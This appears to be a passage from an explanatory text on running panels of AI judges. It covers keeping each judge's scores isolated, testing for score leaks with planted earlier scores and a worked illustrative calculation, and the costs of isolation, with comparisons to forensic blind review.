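Some useful context also contains scores. Lail and Markham put a scored example in the prompt to steady the judge's scale, but the score came from a single run of the same model. One unusually harsh score could affect all four answers that the judge scored alongside it. An organiser who needs examples could instead show the same small set for every item, with scores that people have checked. These examples would still influence the judge, but one item's accidental score would not affect another's.

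The software should lock first scores only after every judge has returned one. If a request fails, the retry should use the original prompt, even if the other judges have finished. The organiser also shouldn't rerun a judge just because its score looks odd beside the others, since that would make the panel's scores more alike even though no judge had seen another's score.

Discussion can then begin, and the organiser can limit it to items where the judges disagree. The evaluation software in *LLM-FACETS* (2026) has several judges score the same input independently, and reports each judge's score and reasoning, the mean or median, and the spread. A wide spread marks an item as contested, but a narrow spread is less informative because isolated judges can share a mistake. If the judges revise their scores, the organiser should still measure agreement from their first scores.

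### Testing for leaks with planted scores

An organiser can check whether isolation works by planting earlier scores where the system normally stores them. The same judge scores the same answers from 0 to 5 in three runs, and the software builds its prompts as usual each time. The store contains no earlier scores in the first run, a 2 for every answer in the second, and a 5 for every answer in the third. The planted scores are unrelated to the answers' quality, so if none of them reach the judge, the three averages should differ only by chance.

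Suppose they come out like this:

| Planted score | Average new score | Average if the judge only averaged in the planted score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | – |
| 2 | 3.4 | 3.52 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 4.12 |

The averaging formula used earlier for GPT-4.1, with weight *w* on the planted score, needs one more term, *d*, for any change that occurs whenever an earlier score is present, whatever the number:

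new score = (1 − *w*) × own score + *w* × planted score + *d*.

Raising the planted score by 3 points raised the average by 0.6, so *w* = 0.6 / 3 = 0.2. If this pull were the only effect, a planted score of 2 would give an average of 0.8 × 3.9 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.52, and a planted score of 5 would give 4.12. Both actual averages are 0.12 lower, so *d* = −0.12. The judge moves its scores toward the planted one and also marks answers down slightly when they come with an earlier score.

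An audit without the first group would find the pull but miss the second effect. It would establish only that 0.8 × own score + *d* = 3.0, which fits an own score of 3.9 with a *d* of −0.12, but also an own score of 3.75 with no *d*. Comparing the other two groups can't show which is correct, because *d* lowers both groups' scores equally.

The omission could hide a much larger problem. If a judge took 0.4 points off every answer with an earlier score, whatever that score was, the second and third groups would have the same average, and the organiser would conclude that nothing had leaked. GPT-4.1 behaved almost this way when Kapetanovic and colleagues warned it to disregard earlier scores.

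Leaving out the group with a planted 2 would also be a mistake. The averages of 3.9 and 4.0 are close only because an upward pull of 0.22 and a drop of 0.12 partly cancel.

The drop, *d*, is harder to measure than the pull, *w*. If each average has an independent standard error of 0.1, the 95% interval for *w* runs from about 0.11 to 0.29, which is clearly above zero. The interval for *d* runs from about −0.33 to 0.09, which includes zero. Halving the standard error would narrow the interval for *d* just enough to exclude zero, but would take about four times as many scores.

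The calculation also assumes that the pull is the same along the whole scale. A fourth group shown a planted score of 3.5 would test this, since the formula predicts an average of 3.70 for that group. Another group could see the same layout with the words "earlier score unavailable" in place of the score, to check whether the drop comes from the score itself or from knowing there was an earlier attempt.

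Three equal averages don't prove that the system kept the planted scores from the judge, because the judge may have received them without changing its ratings. The organiser should also search the saved prompts for the scores. A separate test with the scores placed directly in the prompt would show whether they affect this judge's ratings. If they don't, comparing averages can't detect a leak with this judge, and a leak might still sway a different model in the same system.

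### What isolation costs

Judges who score separately can't correct each other. Suppose three judges score a computer program, and only one notices that it crashes when the input is empty. They give it 2, 5 and 5, so the median is 5 and the crash has no effect on the result. In a discussion, the first judge could have pointed it out. A second stage recovers such corrections only if the other judges check the claim instead of copying the score.

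Withholding context can leave raters without information they need, because someone has to decide what to show them before they have seen the case and may get it wrong. *Decision-making at the crime scene*, a review of research on crime-scene investigators, found it unclear how to apply sequential unmasking to their work. A handwriting expert can easily study a disputed document before seeing the suspect's writing, but an investigator may need some background to know what to look for.

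Isolating AI judges adds no calls, but asking them to reconsider contested items does. Three judges scoring 100 items make 300 calls whether or not they see each other's scores. If 25 items are contested and every judge reconsiders them once, that adds 75 calls, or a quarter more. Isolated judges can also work at the same time, because none has to wait for another's score. In a laboratory, the extra work takes staff time, because one person must screen each case file and another must repeat the analysis blind.

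Raters who can't see each other's scores will disagree more often, and some of that disagreement is ordinary inconsistency. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite a study in which fingerprint experts who examined the same prints twice reached a different conclusion 10% of the time. To resolve a disagreement, an organiser can take the median, ask for another opinion, or have someone read the raters' reasons and decide. That person is also a rater, and should score the item before seeing the other scores.
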